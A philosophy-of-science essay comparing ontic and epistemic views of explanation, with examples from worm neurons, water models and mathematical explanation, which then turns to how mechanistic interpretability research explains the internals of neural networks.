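It sounds wrong to say that Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential, because Jon explains it by lecturing about it and the ions explain it by producing it. Craver concludes that "explain" has several senses, and that all of them except the one that applies to the ions require someone to give, read or understand an explanation. This exception lets people say that undiscovered phenomena have explanations, or that some explanations are too complex for anyone to grasp. Craver thinks these sentences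 would be awkward or nonsensical if every explanation were a representation.

Statements such as "this phenomenon has an explanation" are weaker evidence than they seem that explanations are things in the world. They may mean that there is a true account to be found, just as an equation can have a solution that nobody has ever written down. Craver acknowledges a related point from Aizawa, that a follower of Hempel could say an event has an explanation if someone who knew the laws could rationally expect it, even if nobody ever does.

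The ambiguity alone would not show that the worldly sense comes first, so Craver turns to what makes explanations good. If Jon teaches that black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell, produce the action potential, his students might follow every word but would have only an illusion of understanding. Being easy to follow doesn't make an explanation good, and being true isn't enough either. Men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant, and anyone can derive from this that a particular man who takes them won't. The derivation has the same logical form as many good explanations, so Craver thinks its fault must be that, in the world, the pills make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant.

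Craver makes the same complaint about psychological theories. Paul Churchland proposed that understanding something means activating a prototype, a pattern stored in the brain's network of neurons. Craver imagines Ike, a 30-year-old bookie who belongs to a gang, plays the guitar and weighs 210 pounds. Thinking of Ike may activate all of this at once. His gang membership might help explain why he is a bookie, but his weight probably doesn't, and the theory can't separate the two without an account of which facts in the world make a difference to his being a bookie.

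Craver concludes that a representation conveys explanatory information only if it describes an explanation in the world. He adds that such explanations need not be causal, since laws or symmetries might also count, and that the world doesn't determine how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture. His examples strongly support the claim that good explanations have to describe the right structure accurately. They give much less reason to call that structure an explanation, just as the fact that a good map has to match the coastline doesn't make the coastline a map.

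### Explaining as something people do

Bechtel and Abrahamsen agree that mechanisms are real systems in nature and that correct models describe them accurately. But they regard explaining as a cognitive activity that people carry out with mental images, diagrams, equations or physical models. They point out that scientists sometimes give incorrect mechanistic explanations, which match no mechanism in nature, and that many mechanisms were operating long before anyone discovered them and used them to explain something.

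Craver can reply that an incorrect explanation is an explanation only in the sense that a text is one. The point about discovery is even less decisive, because both sides rely on it. Worms had touch neurons before there were biologists. From this, Craver infers that the explanation of the worms' behaviour already existed, while Bechtel and Abrahamsen infer that only the mechanism did.

Their approach does draw attention to how representations help scientists reason, which Craver treats as a separate topic. For example, the biochemist Christian de Duve recalled how an unexpected failure in his work on a liver enzyme led him to discover the lysosome, a compartment in which cells break down waste. He remembered another scientist's diagrams of granules clumping together in acid and concluded that the enzyme was probably attached to some structure in the cell.

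### Is worldly talk a figure of speech?

Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, denies that "explain" has a worldly sense. One test for ambiguity is to join two uses of a word and see whether they clash. "The mistakes and the patients were committed" clashes because "committed" has a different meaning for each noun. "The investigator and the oxygen canisters explained why the ValuJet crash occurred" also clashes, much like Craver's sentence about Jon and the ions.

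But "explain" fails other tests for ambiguity. An apparent contradiction can be true if it uses an ambiguous word in two senses, as when someone beside a river says "That bank is not a bank". Wright can find no true reading of "To explain is to not explain". He concludes that the sentence about the canisters clashes only because one half of it is figurative. People say that a car refuses to start without thinking that it has a will, and they are also speaking figuratively when they say that canisters explain a crash. Wright reads other sentences as shorthand, so that "Mechanistic explanations involve mechanisms" means that they involve representations of mechanisms.

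Wright also argues that "explain" doesn't behave like "cause". Loud noises caused the musician Joe Strummer's hearing loss in the past, but they explain it now. Slipping on a banana peel can cause someone to fall, but it can't "explain" someone to fall. These examples show that the two verbs aren't synonyms, which an ontic theorist can accept. "Responsible for" is a better comparison. The present-tense sentence "Loud noises are responsible for Strummer's hearing loss" is a literal statement about the world.

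*What can polysemy tell us about theories of explanation?* (Şerban 2017) proposes that "explain" has a family of related senses, which arise through "transfer of meaning", in which a word that applies to one thing comes to apply to another connected with it. Wright allows that philosophers could introduce a sense in which explanations are things in the world, but he thinks they would gain nothing, because they already have the word "mechanism". This is probably his best point, and it doesn't depend on any of the linguistic tests.

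### Wright and van Eck's case against ontic explanation

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, grant that "explanation" is ambiguous in some ways. It can refer to the act of explaining, which may take seven minutes, or to the product, which may be complicated. They set out the case for the ontic conception in eight steps, which amount to this:

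1. People use "explanation" in different senses, so the word is ambiguous.
2. One legitimate sense refers to things in the world.
3. All the other senses refer to explanatory texts.
4. Such texts only represent actual explanations.
5. Therefore, actual explanations are things in the world.

Wright and van Eck object that the second step doesn't follow from the first. Its defenders appeal to sentences such as "the moon explains the tides", which Wright and van Eck consider figurative. They use an example from David-Hillel Ruben to argue that such sentences aren't literally true:

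- The hurricane explains the loss of life.
- The hurricane is the event that *The Times* reported on Tuesday.
- So the event that *The Times* reported on Tuesday explains the loss of life.

If explaining were a relation between events, as causing is, it would hold however anyone described the events. Wright and van Eck think it is literally false that explaining holds regardless of description, so they conclude that it is not a relation between events.

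Sheredos (2019), in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, sees no reason for an ontic theorist to agree. Sheredos released this reply himself in April, remarking that journals rarely publish such short responses. In the worldly sense, the conclusion is true, because the event that killed those people is the same whether or not a newspaper reported it. The conclusion seems false only to someone who already thinks that explaining depends on how a description helps people understand. Sheredos seems right that the example begs the question. It may show that "explain" has a sense in which the description matters, but it doesn't show that this is its only sense.

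Sheredos also thinks Craver rejects the last two steps, since Craver counts texts as explanations in a separate sense of the word. Craver's chapter supports both readings. He lists four common uses of the word "explanation", but he also writes: "The explanations are in the world. The scientist's task is to describe them."

#### Single events and general explanations

Wright and van Eck next argue that ontic explanations would be of little scientific interest. Ontic theorists usually give examples of single events, such as a photon making a detector click, but scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event. The failure of Smith's pancreas matters to Smith's diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how bodies regulate blood sugar. Kinds and classes have no causal powers. The class of all hammerings, for example, can't drive in a nail. Wright and van Eck conclude that if explanations are the causes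 themselves, they can't be general.

An ontic theorist might respond that the general features of mechanisms are things in the world. Wright and van Eck answer that abstraction is a cognitive process, so whatever it deals with must be cognitive too. This doesn't follow, since people can sort stones by weight, but the stones' weights don't depend on the sorting. Wright and van Eck concede that ontic theorists could also appeal to general causation or to facts, but they think each option would bring new problems.

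Sheredos accepts part of Wright and van Eck's argument, since he argued in 2016 that the ontic conception can't account for general explanations. But scientists also explain single events, such as why one neuron fired on one occasion, and the ontic conception may suit those explanations. He would keep both conceptions and use them to analyse different kinds of success. He adds that if "explanatory" in Wright and van Eck's title means "epistemically explanatory", then of course an ontic explanation isn't explanatory.

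#### A compromise or a concession?

In 2013, Phyllis Illari proposed that philosophers stop asking what explanations are and instead ask which ontic and epistemic constraints a good explanation must satisfy. Wright and van Eck think that in doing so she concedes the debate to the epistemic side, because only a representation can satisfy a constraint such as accuracy, and people who think explanations are representations already want them to be accurate.

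Bokulich finds a similar problem in Craver's own writing. Craver calls explanation one kind of scientific success, and he wants a theory that separates good explanations from bad ones. These statements become nonsense if "cause" replaces "explanation", because causes aren't scientific achievements, and a cause is neither a good nor a bad explanation until someone cites it.

Sheredos replies that Craver can use "explanation" to mean a representation when discussing good and bad explanations, and to mean a thing in the world when discussing what those representations have to match. He also asks why the epistemic side should claim victory, when an ontic theorist could just as well say that their opponents have conceded by admitting that the world helps decide which explanations succeed. Bokulich's substitution shows that Craver moves between senses without always saying so, which makes his view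 confusing but not false. The compromise no longer identifies explanations with mechanisms, but it keeps the claim that good explanations show where a phenomenon fits in the world's structure.

### Representing what needs explaining

Bokulich argues that representations also shape the explanandum. On her "eikonic" conception (from the Greek word for a representation), scientists explain, in the first instance, a phenomenon as their research community represents it. One of Bokulich's examples is Helen Longino's study of research on human aggression. Some researchers treat aggression as a disposition and others as an episode. Molecular geneticists measure people's genes but not their family environment or economic status, while researchers who study social environments do the reverse. Some apparent disagreements between such fields may arise because researchers are explaining different things.

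Even a single field may need several representations. Chemists have proposed hundreds of models of water, and none reproduces all of the liquid's key properties. Models with rigid molecules help explain how water responds to an electric field, but explaining its vibrations requires molecules that stretch and bend. In 2014 Izadi and colleagues tested models that represent the molecule by three point charges, comparing their results for six properties of liquid water. The models closest to the values from quantum mechanics did poorly. Making one feature of a simplified model more realistic can therefore make its results less accurate.

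Bokulich concludes that judging an explanation requires asking both whether it accounts for the phenomenon as represented and whether that representation suits the question. A biologist who has explained why worms "reverse when touched" should also ask whether this description leaves too much out, such as what the worms were already doing.

These cases show that scientists have to choose how to describe a phenomenon before they can explain it, but not that they explain the description. A doctor who describes an illness as a fever and then finds its cause has explained the fever. Bokulich seems to allow for this by calling the representation the immediate target of an explanation but not its ultimate one. She also accepts that the world limits which representations are adequate, so her view is closer to Craver's than the names of their views suggest.

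### Once the word is settled

Wright and van Eck deny that the dispute is merely terminological, because the two sides hold incompatible views of what explanations are. But much of it disappears if everyone uses "mechanism" for the thing in the world and "account" for the representation. Both sides can then agree that the worm's touch mechanism existed before any biologist gave an account of it. They can also agree that accounts may be false, incomplete or badly written, and that an account of the action potential that cites black holes fails even if people find it satisfying.

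The dispute over false models is similarly narrow. Bokulich argues that Newton's forces explain the tides even if they are fictions, because the Newtonian model correctly captures what the tides depend on. Craver says models with false assumptions can convey true information about an explanation without being true representations of it. Both value such models for what they get right and differ mainly over whether to say the models explain.

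Another disagreement concerns general explanations, such as a biologist's account of why worms reverse when touched. The account isn't about any one worm, and philosophers still disagree about whether its correctness depends only on features that many worms share or also on choices that scientists make.

Another disagreement concerns the standards for a good account. An accurate description of everything relevant to the worm's reversal might be too long for anybody to follow. For Craver, this would be a problem of communication, since a mechanism can be too complex for humans to understand and still be the explanation. Bokulich thinks explanations aim to further a scientific community's understanding, so an account that nobody could understand would fail as an explanation.

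The change of words also leaves relevance unexplained. Craver says that an explanation in the world consists of all and only the relevant features of a mechanism. But by the standard of Salmon-completeness, which he later proposed with Kaplan, the relevant features depend on a foil, which people choose.

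## Whether the world alone settles what is relevant

Suppose a worm backs away from a hair rather than staying still. People who disagree about whether its neurons deserve the name "explanation" can still ask whether the world alone determines which of its parts are relevant to that contrast. Craver's reasons for an ontic view suggest an argument that it does:

1. Two accounts can have the same form and be equally true, though only one of them explains.
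2. The difference between them must therefore lie in what they describe.
3. Once someone has chosen a contrast, what makes a difference to it doesn't depend on anyone's interests or beliefs.
4. So relevance is a relation in the world.

### Kennedy and the planets

The usual support for the opening premise is an example like the flagpole and its shadow, where the same equation gives either length from the other. Van Fraassen answered with a story in which someone builds a tower to a particular height so that its shadow will reach a certain terrace. He thinks the shadow's length explains the tower's height in that context. But the explanation seems to be the builder's plan for the shadow, which came before the tower, rather than the shadow itself.

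In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection about the relevance relation, the part of van Fraassen's why-question that determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. As they read him, this can be any relation at all. For any two true statements, we can therefore define a relation that holds only between them. In a context with that relation, one statement is the only explanation of the other.

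Kitcher and Salmon's example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of where the stars and planets were that day counts as an answer. The description is consistent with modern astronomy, so van Fraassen can't reject it as false.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On this view, the questioner's interests determine only which of the factors already recognised in accepted science are relevant, so van Fraassen too would reject the question about Kennedy.

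This answers the charge that anything can explain anything, but it leaves relevance dependent on what scientists accept. Lloyd and Anderson add that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. An ontic theorist would call this an understandable mistake, because the planets were never relevant. Lloyd and Anderson think explanatory practice can't settle this disagreement, since people can judge what is objectively relevant only by using their best theories. They are right that nobody can check relevance without a theory. But scientists revise their lists of relevant factors after experiments, which is easier to understand if they are trying to get something right.

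The step to the second premise faces another difficulty, which is that two accounts might describe the same things but differ in how they fit with other accounts. Kitcher himself held that explanations unify many phenomena under a few patterns of argument. Similarly, C. Mantzavinos argues that models in neoclassical economics explain because they bring many kinds of market under the same principles, without identifying causes. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, replies that the models unify real markets only if their assumptions about economies are true. The economist Alfred Eichner thought many of those assumptions were false. If he was right, the models don't unify real markets. Unification may therefore be part of what makes an account explain, but the account must still describe the world correctly.

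A description of real causal processes can also fail to identify what is relevant. When a chalky cue ball hits another ball, it passes on both momentum and chalk, but only the momentum explains why the second ball moves. Christopher Hitchcock argues in *Discussion* (1995) that Salmon's network of causal processes and interactions is too sparse to determine what is explanatorily relevant. Craver and Kaplan avoid this problem by using Woodward's account, on which the chalk is irrelevant because removing it would not change the second ball's motion.

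### Choosing a contrast and variables

The third premise allows that people choose the contrast, but this need not make relevance subjective. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Someone has to say which speed they want to know, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. According to Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, many philosophers, including Woodward, think of explanation in the same way, holding that interests determine the question and that a fully specified question has only one correct explanation.

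But even a precise contrast may not determine a single list of relevant factors, because the list also depends on the variables. In the worm, the VA motor neurons drive backward crawling and the VB motor neurons drive forward crawling. Let *a* be 1 when VA is active and *b* be 1 when VB is active, and otherwise let each be 0. A biologist could also describe the same activity by the sum *s* = *a* + *b* and the difference *d* = *a* − *b*:

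| | *a* | *b* | *s* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling backward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crawling forward | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the original variables, only *a* distinguishes going backward from staying still, while both *a* and *b* distinguish going backward from going forward. With the new variables, both *s* and *d* distinguish going backward from staying still, while only *d* distinguishes going backward from going forward. The lists of relevant factors differ even though both sets of variables describe the same worm and we can calculate either set from the other.

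The world does give some reason to prefer *a* and *b*. They correspond to separate cells, and a biologist can kill one class while leaving the other intact. Marc Lange makes a more general proposal, which Wayne discusses, that a combination of properties can explain something only if it enters "as a unit" into an explanation of the relevant law. A seesaw tips to the right because this lowers its centre of mass, and the centre of mass appears as a unit in the formula for gravitational energy. Someone could also calculate the centre of mass of a cloud of charged particles governed by electromagnetic forces, but it has no such role there.

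Wayne objects to what Lange's proposal implies about Archimedes' principle, which equates the upward force on a submerged object with the weight of the fluid it displaces. In hydrodynamics, that weight is merely the product of the fluid's density, the object's volume and the strength of gravity. But the weight appears as a single quantity when physicists derive the principle from the conservation of energy, so Lange concludes that it explains the force in hydrodynamics too. Wayne finds it odd that an explanation in hydrodynamics should depend on a separate theory. He thinks the principle explains the force because it helps people predict the effects of interventions, one of the field's goals. Yet the principle can serve this goal only because the force does depend on the weight of the displaced fluid.

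Considerations like these narrow the choice of variables but sometimes leave more than one option. The world often settles how fine-grained the variables should be. If any firing rate above some threshold produces the same reversal, the exact rate is irrelevant to why the worm reversed. But whole VA neurons and quarters of them both make a difference to the worm's direction, so making a difference doesn't settle which to treat as the parts. Franklin-Hall calls mechanists' standards for choosing parts and levels "promissory notes".

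The argument therefore establishes a slightly weaker claim than its conclusion. Once we choose a contrast and a set of variables, whether one of those variables makes a difference doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But until we choose the variables, there may be no single list of "all and only the relevant factors". Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, makes a similar general point that our categories and models can be relative to what we know and still be objective.

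### Do contrasts determine the kind of relevance?

There are also different kinds of relevance, and van Fraassen holds that context determines which kind a questioner has in mind. In *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2022), Christopher Pincock proposes instead that every explanation is of a contrast, and that each type of contrast has its own kind of relevance. On this view, there can be many kinds of relevance even though context has almost no role in determining what genuinely explains what.

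"Why did this worm reverse rather than stay still?" contrasts two things that one animal might do, so the relevant facts are about what happened to that animal or inside it. "Why do worms of this species back away from touch rather than ignore it?" contrasts two traits that a species might have, so the relevant facts are about evolution. If the contrast determines what is relevant in this way, a separate relevance relation is unnecessary.

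One sentence can express several contrasts. The question about the single worm could concern its backward movement alone or its whole response to touch. Pincock can treat these as different contrasts because they have different explananda. But he also needs a way to tell contrasts apart without first asking what sort of answer someone wants. Otherwise the questioner's interests would still determine the kind of relevance, even if we called this a choice of contrast.

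### Illari's two sets of constraints

Relevance might also depend, less directly, on what people can understand. Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that a good mechanistic explanation must both describe the entities, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon and give scientists a model they can understand, manipulate and communicate.

Illari shows that neither aim is enough on its own. Plato's image of the soul as a chariot with two horses pulling in different directions helps people think about inner conflict, but it is not a literal description of the soul. A scientist who points at something and says "it's that thing, there" may have picked out the right cause, but has told the listener little.

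Craver gives priority to the ontic aim because a model can lead people to expect a phenomenon without explaining it. Illari gives a parallel argument on Bechtel's behalf: someone can identify the causal structure behind a phenomenon without explaining it, if nobody gains any understanding. Each argument assumes that the aim it supports is the main purpose of explanation, so neither can persuade an opponent. This is a fair criticism of arguments about explanation as a whole, but Craver could accept it and still hold that *relevance* is entirely an ontic matter.

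Illari replies to this too, arguing that some epistemic constraints affect what an account includes. Colouring the ribosomes in a diagram of protein synthesis helps students without adding information about ribosomes, but choosing which details to leave out changes the account's content. Scientists omit some details because they make no difference and others because a simpler account is easier to use, and they often can't tell which reason applies. What they find simple also changes as they learn about the world. Newton's idea that bodies act on each other at a distance once seemed unintelligible. Illari therefore thinks ontic and epistemic constraints are deeply entangled. This is good evidence that scientists can't easily separate relevance from convenience, but it doesn't follow that there is no difference between them.

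Dingmar van Eck extended Illari's account in 2015. He argued that scientists can meet neither aim until they discover the causal roles of a mechanism and its components. A component's causal role is its contribution to what the larger system does. A biologist studying the touch neuron ALML needs some idea of its role to know which of its activities to describe. Van Eck concludes that this challenges ontic readings of mechanistic explanation. His argument shows that discovering a mechanism requires hypotheses about what its parts are for, but whether a hypothesis about ALML's role is correct depends on facts about the worm.

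Sheredos doubts that the two aims combine as smoothly as Illari suggests. In 2016 he argued that scientists can't achieve generality simply by describing mechanisms accurately. Neuroscientists speak of "the mechanism of the action potential", but they study many different neurons. An account that closely fits pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex, won't fit the fast-firing Purkinje cells of the cerebellum as closely. Scientists have to decide which cells the account should cover, and Sheredos thinks the norms governing this decision are independent of accuracy and may come before it. He therefore describes good explanatory practice as a process with separate phases of epistemic and ontic success.

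If Sheredos is right, scope is another choice that affects relevance. A feature that only pyramidal cells have may be relevant to how they fire but not to how neurons in general fire. As with the contrast, however, scientists choose the cells but not what those cells have in common.

Hochstein goes further than Illari and treats every scientific explanation as having a communicative, a representational and an ontic dimension. He argues that the goals of each dimension support those of the others. People value knowledge of what a phenomenon depends on because it helps them predict and control it, and they value successful predictions because these show that their account is accurate. This explains why scientists care about relevance, but it gives no reason to think that their caring makes anything relevant.

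### Models that misdescribe

Idealised models are a harder test for the ontic view, because they seem to explain by describing things that don't exist. In one of Hochstein's examples, physicists can model the abrupt change from liquid to gas in a boiling pot of water only by treating the pot of water as infinitely large.

A toy formula shows how the false assumption of infinitely many molecules can still convey something true. Suppose a quantity equals tanh(*Nx*), where *N* is the number of molecules and *x* measures how far the temperature is from boiling point. The quantity moves from −1 to 1 as *x* passes zero. When *x* is 0.001, the quantity is about 0.1 for 100 molecules but almost exactly 1 for 10,000. If *N* were infinite, the quantity would jump at zero. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so no thermometer could distinguish its steep change from a jump. The infinite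 model therefore correctly implies that the exact number of molecules no longer matters at this scale, even though it misstates that number.

The Navier-Stokes equations, which physicists use for flowing water, treat it as a continuous substance and leave out its molecules. Hochstein points out that physicists still need to know something about the molecules to use the equations. Mark Povich's example is liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up. The unmodified equations fail for these fluids because the equations don't allow for a preferred direction. Angela Potochnik, writing about similar models in evolutionary biology, accepts that scientists need such background knowledge but argues that the idealised model explains without it, since adding the details would obscure the pattern. Hochstein replies that an explanation includes more than any one model. Whichever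 of them is right about where the explanation ends, the shape of the molecules helps determine when the equations apply.

Wayne's example from physics is more difficult. When two black holes spiral together, they give off gravitational waves. Older models of these waves divide space into near and far zones, approximate Einstein's equations in each and match the results at the boundary. A method introduced in 2006 borrows techniques from quantum physics and includes entities that Einstein's theory rules out. Within months, it reproduced results that had taken years to derive. Wayne once argued that only the older models explain the waves. He now thinks models based on the newer method can also explain them for physicists who value understanding, because the same techniques unify phenomena in many fields.

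This is a good case for allowing different communities to have different standards of explanation, but a weaker one against ontic relevance, because both methods trace the waves to the same things, such as the black holes' masses and orbit. The physicists agree about which changes to the black holes would change the waves, but disagree about what makes an account illuminating.

### Twenty-three strawberries

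Some explanations seem to rest on mathematics rather than causes. In an example of Lange's, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. It is easy to explain why she failed with 23 when she would have succeeded with 24, since the number of strawberries made the difference. But Lange wants to explain why no attempt with 23 could have worked. The foil is then an equal division of 23 uncut strawberries, which no intervention could bring about, so Woodward's test doesn't apply.

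The arithmetic also works in reverse. If the children received equal shares of whole strawberries, their mother didn't have exactly 23. But this doesn't explain why she didn't, which may depend on what the shop sold. As Craver and Povich argued in 2017, an account of mathematical explanation has to exclude such reversals. The two strawberry arguments are another pair that are alike in form though only one explains. The mathematics is the same in both, so it can't be what separates them. The obvious difference is that the number of strawberries she has affects how she can share them, and not the other way round.

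Povich defends a broader ontic view, on which an account explains a phenomenon by giving approximately true information about what the phenomenon depends on. Causes are one kind of thing it can depend on, and mathematical facts could be another. He combines this with conventionalism, which traces mathematical truths to the rules people adopt for using mathematical concepts. In their editorial for Philosophical Problems in Science (2023), Abel Peña and Cory Wright identify a tension between the two views. If facts are made up of things in the world, a mathematical explanation can easily be ontic, but it is hard to see how conventions could be responsible for them. If facts are only true propositions, conventionalism is more plausible, but the explanation may no longer be ontic.

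Even if Povich is right about conventions, those conventions wouldn't make relevance depend on an inquirer's interests. People could adopt different rules for the word "three", but a mother who gave seven of her 23 strawberries to each of her three children would still have two left over.

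## What mechanistic interpretability takes from the philosophy of mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained neural networks by finding their internal mechanisms. They usually can't say how a network performs a given task, even though they can look up every number in it and repeat every run exactly. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a worm. If the facts determine what is relevant once someone has chosen a contrast and a set of variables, then knowing everything about a system's parts should go a long way towards explaining what it does.

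A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. It processes the text in a series of layers. In a simple layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 0.4. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they change with every text. Training adjusts the weights automatically to improve the predictions, after which they stay the same. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a property that activations encode, such as a text's being in Hebrew. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that a single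 neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in patterns across many neurons.

### Where the name comes from

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the "mechanistic" in the field's name to causal modelling, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. Unlike the new mechanists' idea of a mechanism, this doesn't require organised parts, so a function from touch to crawling would count even if it treated the whole worm as a black box. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrowest definition of "mechanistic" does require parts, because the causal mechanisms must link a network's input to its output through its internal activations.

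Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to how a network classifies an image. A 2021 Anthropic report compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Since then, people have also used "mechanistic" for any study of a network's internals, for the work of one research community, and for interpretability research in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work called mechanistic rarely mentions causality.

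Some researchers want a stricter standard, under which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude a lot, including explanations that cite only induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. A complete account would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. In Craver's terms, an account of the induction heads alone is a mechanism sketch.

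### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to define the field in philosophical terms. Under its definition, an explanation belongs to the field only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it, which may include search tools or several networks working together. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, it would say that a heated rod expanded because its atoms vibrated more and moved further apart, rather than because all metals expand when heated. An explanation is falsifiable if evidence could show it to be wrong.

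Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities", and cite Salmon. They contrast these with epistemic explanations, which may help people predict or understand something by using idealisations that don't correspond to reality. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, their explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether.

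Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" to distinguish accounts that cite real things from those that don't. Craver uses the word differently. For him, the ontic explanation of the pen's fall is whatever actually pushed it, and the story about the aether is just a bad account. Bechtel, who thinks explanations are representations, would also reject that story. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition therefore requires the entities in an explanation to be real, which both sides of the philosophical dispute could accept.

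The word "physical" is also a problem, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as abstract objects. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers whether something so abstract can be a mechanism. Computers usually simulate a network's neurons through operations on large tables of numbers, so no separate piece of hardware corresponds to each neuron. Rabiza answers that a network's description specifies what any hardware must be able to do to run it, and calls such a description a mechanism sketch. By Levy's distinction, the description seems closer to an abstraction. If two chips carry out the same calculations, the difference between them is irrelevant to why the network gave a particular answer. The hardware is relevant to other questions, such as why the answer came too late.

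### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to Craver with their hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. Someone who knows the equation for a pendulum and its starting position doesn't need to store a list of its later positions. Similarly, they argue, a network that performs well on new data must have captured some of the regularities in its training data. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its "ur-explanation", and say that it is present in the network before anyone looks for it.

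This lets them define explanatory faithfulness. An account is explanatorily faithful to a network, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns *x*² − *y*². It might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply their sum by their difference, since (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) gives the same result. For 5 and 3, the first method gives 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gives 8 × 2 = 16. Both accounts are behaviourally faithful. If the activations in the middle of the network are 25 and 9, only the first account is explanatorily faithful.

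Explanatory faithfulness is similar to Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, and it excludes accounts that merely fit the outputs. But an exact copy of the network would match every activation while explaining nothing. An activation that never affects the output also counts as much towards the match as one that determines the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly address this by requiring the causal structure to match at each stage as well, but they still need a separate account of which parts are relevant to a given behaviour.

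To defend their hypothesis, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They first apply it to networks, arguing that networks' good predictions would be a miracle unless networks represented real features of the world. They then apply it to researchers' accounts of networks, arguing that if an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, it probably describes what the network is doing.

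The argument about researchers' accounts is stronger because researchers can check each layer. Good predictions are weaker evidence that a network contains an explanation, since a barometer predicts storms but contains no explanation of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Such a network still has a mechanism that produces its outputs, but calling that mechanism an "implicit explanation" adds little. Wright made the same complaint about ontic explanation in general.

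### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

In 2024 the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that as AI systems grow more complex, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms, by working out their functional organisation. The aim is to find "epistemically relevant elements", robust patterns that sustain a system's behaviour and help explain it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka draw on their paper to contrast this approach with "divide-and-conquer" methods, which explain a system's outputs only in particular contexts.

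Rabiza adds three strategies from the new mechanists. Decomposition divides a system into parts and operations, localisation assigns the operations to the parts, and recomposition puts them back together in a working model. Rabiza's best example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They grouped the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights between them. They found that some neurons detect simple edges, later neurons combine these into lines and early curves, and even later ones detect full curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme, and the artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

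Like the simulations that Baetu recommends, the rebuilt network is strong evidence that the account isn't missing an essential step. But it doesn't show that every part Cammarata and colleagues included was necessary, or that the original network has no other way of detecting curves.

Rabiza's other example shows how hard it is to choose the parts. Researchers at Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. It produced more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. A human judge who wasn't told which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. But the researchers chose how many features to look for, and a larger set divided the same material more finely than a smaller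 one.

Many researchers treat this splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as uniquely correct, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network. The comparison with biology supports only part of this. Organs, cells and molecules fit inside one another, so a correct description of one level doesn't compete with a correct description of another. Rival sets of features for the same layer are more like Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, which cut across the usual parts. An ontic theorist can accept several sets if they all capture causes, but a set isn't correct just because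 people find it useful.

Williams and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that researchers can't study mechanisms apart from behaviour. Researchers have to identify a phenomenon before they can look for the mechanism behind it, and careful tests of behaviour can rule out some hypotheses about that mechanism. This is true even though many different methods could produce the same outputs, which is a common argument for looking inside networks. Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers. If it makes most of its mistakes when it has to carry a digit, it may be adding column by column. If its mistakes cluster on sums that seldom appear in its training data, it may have memorised many of the answers. Such tests don't prove either hypothesis, but they help researchers decide what to look for inside the network.

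### When researchers know every weight

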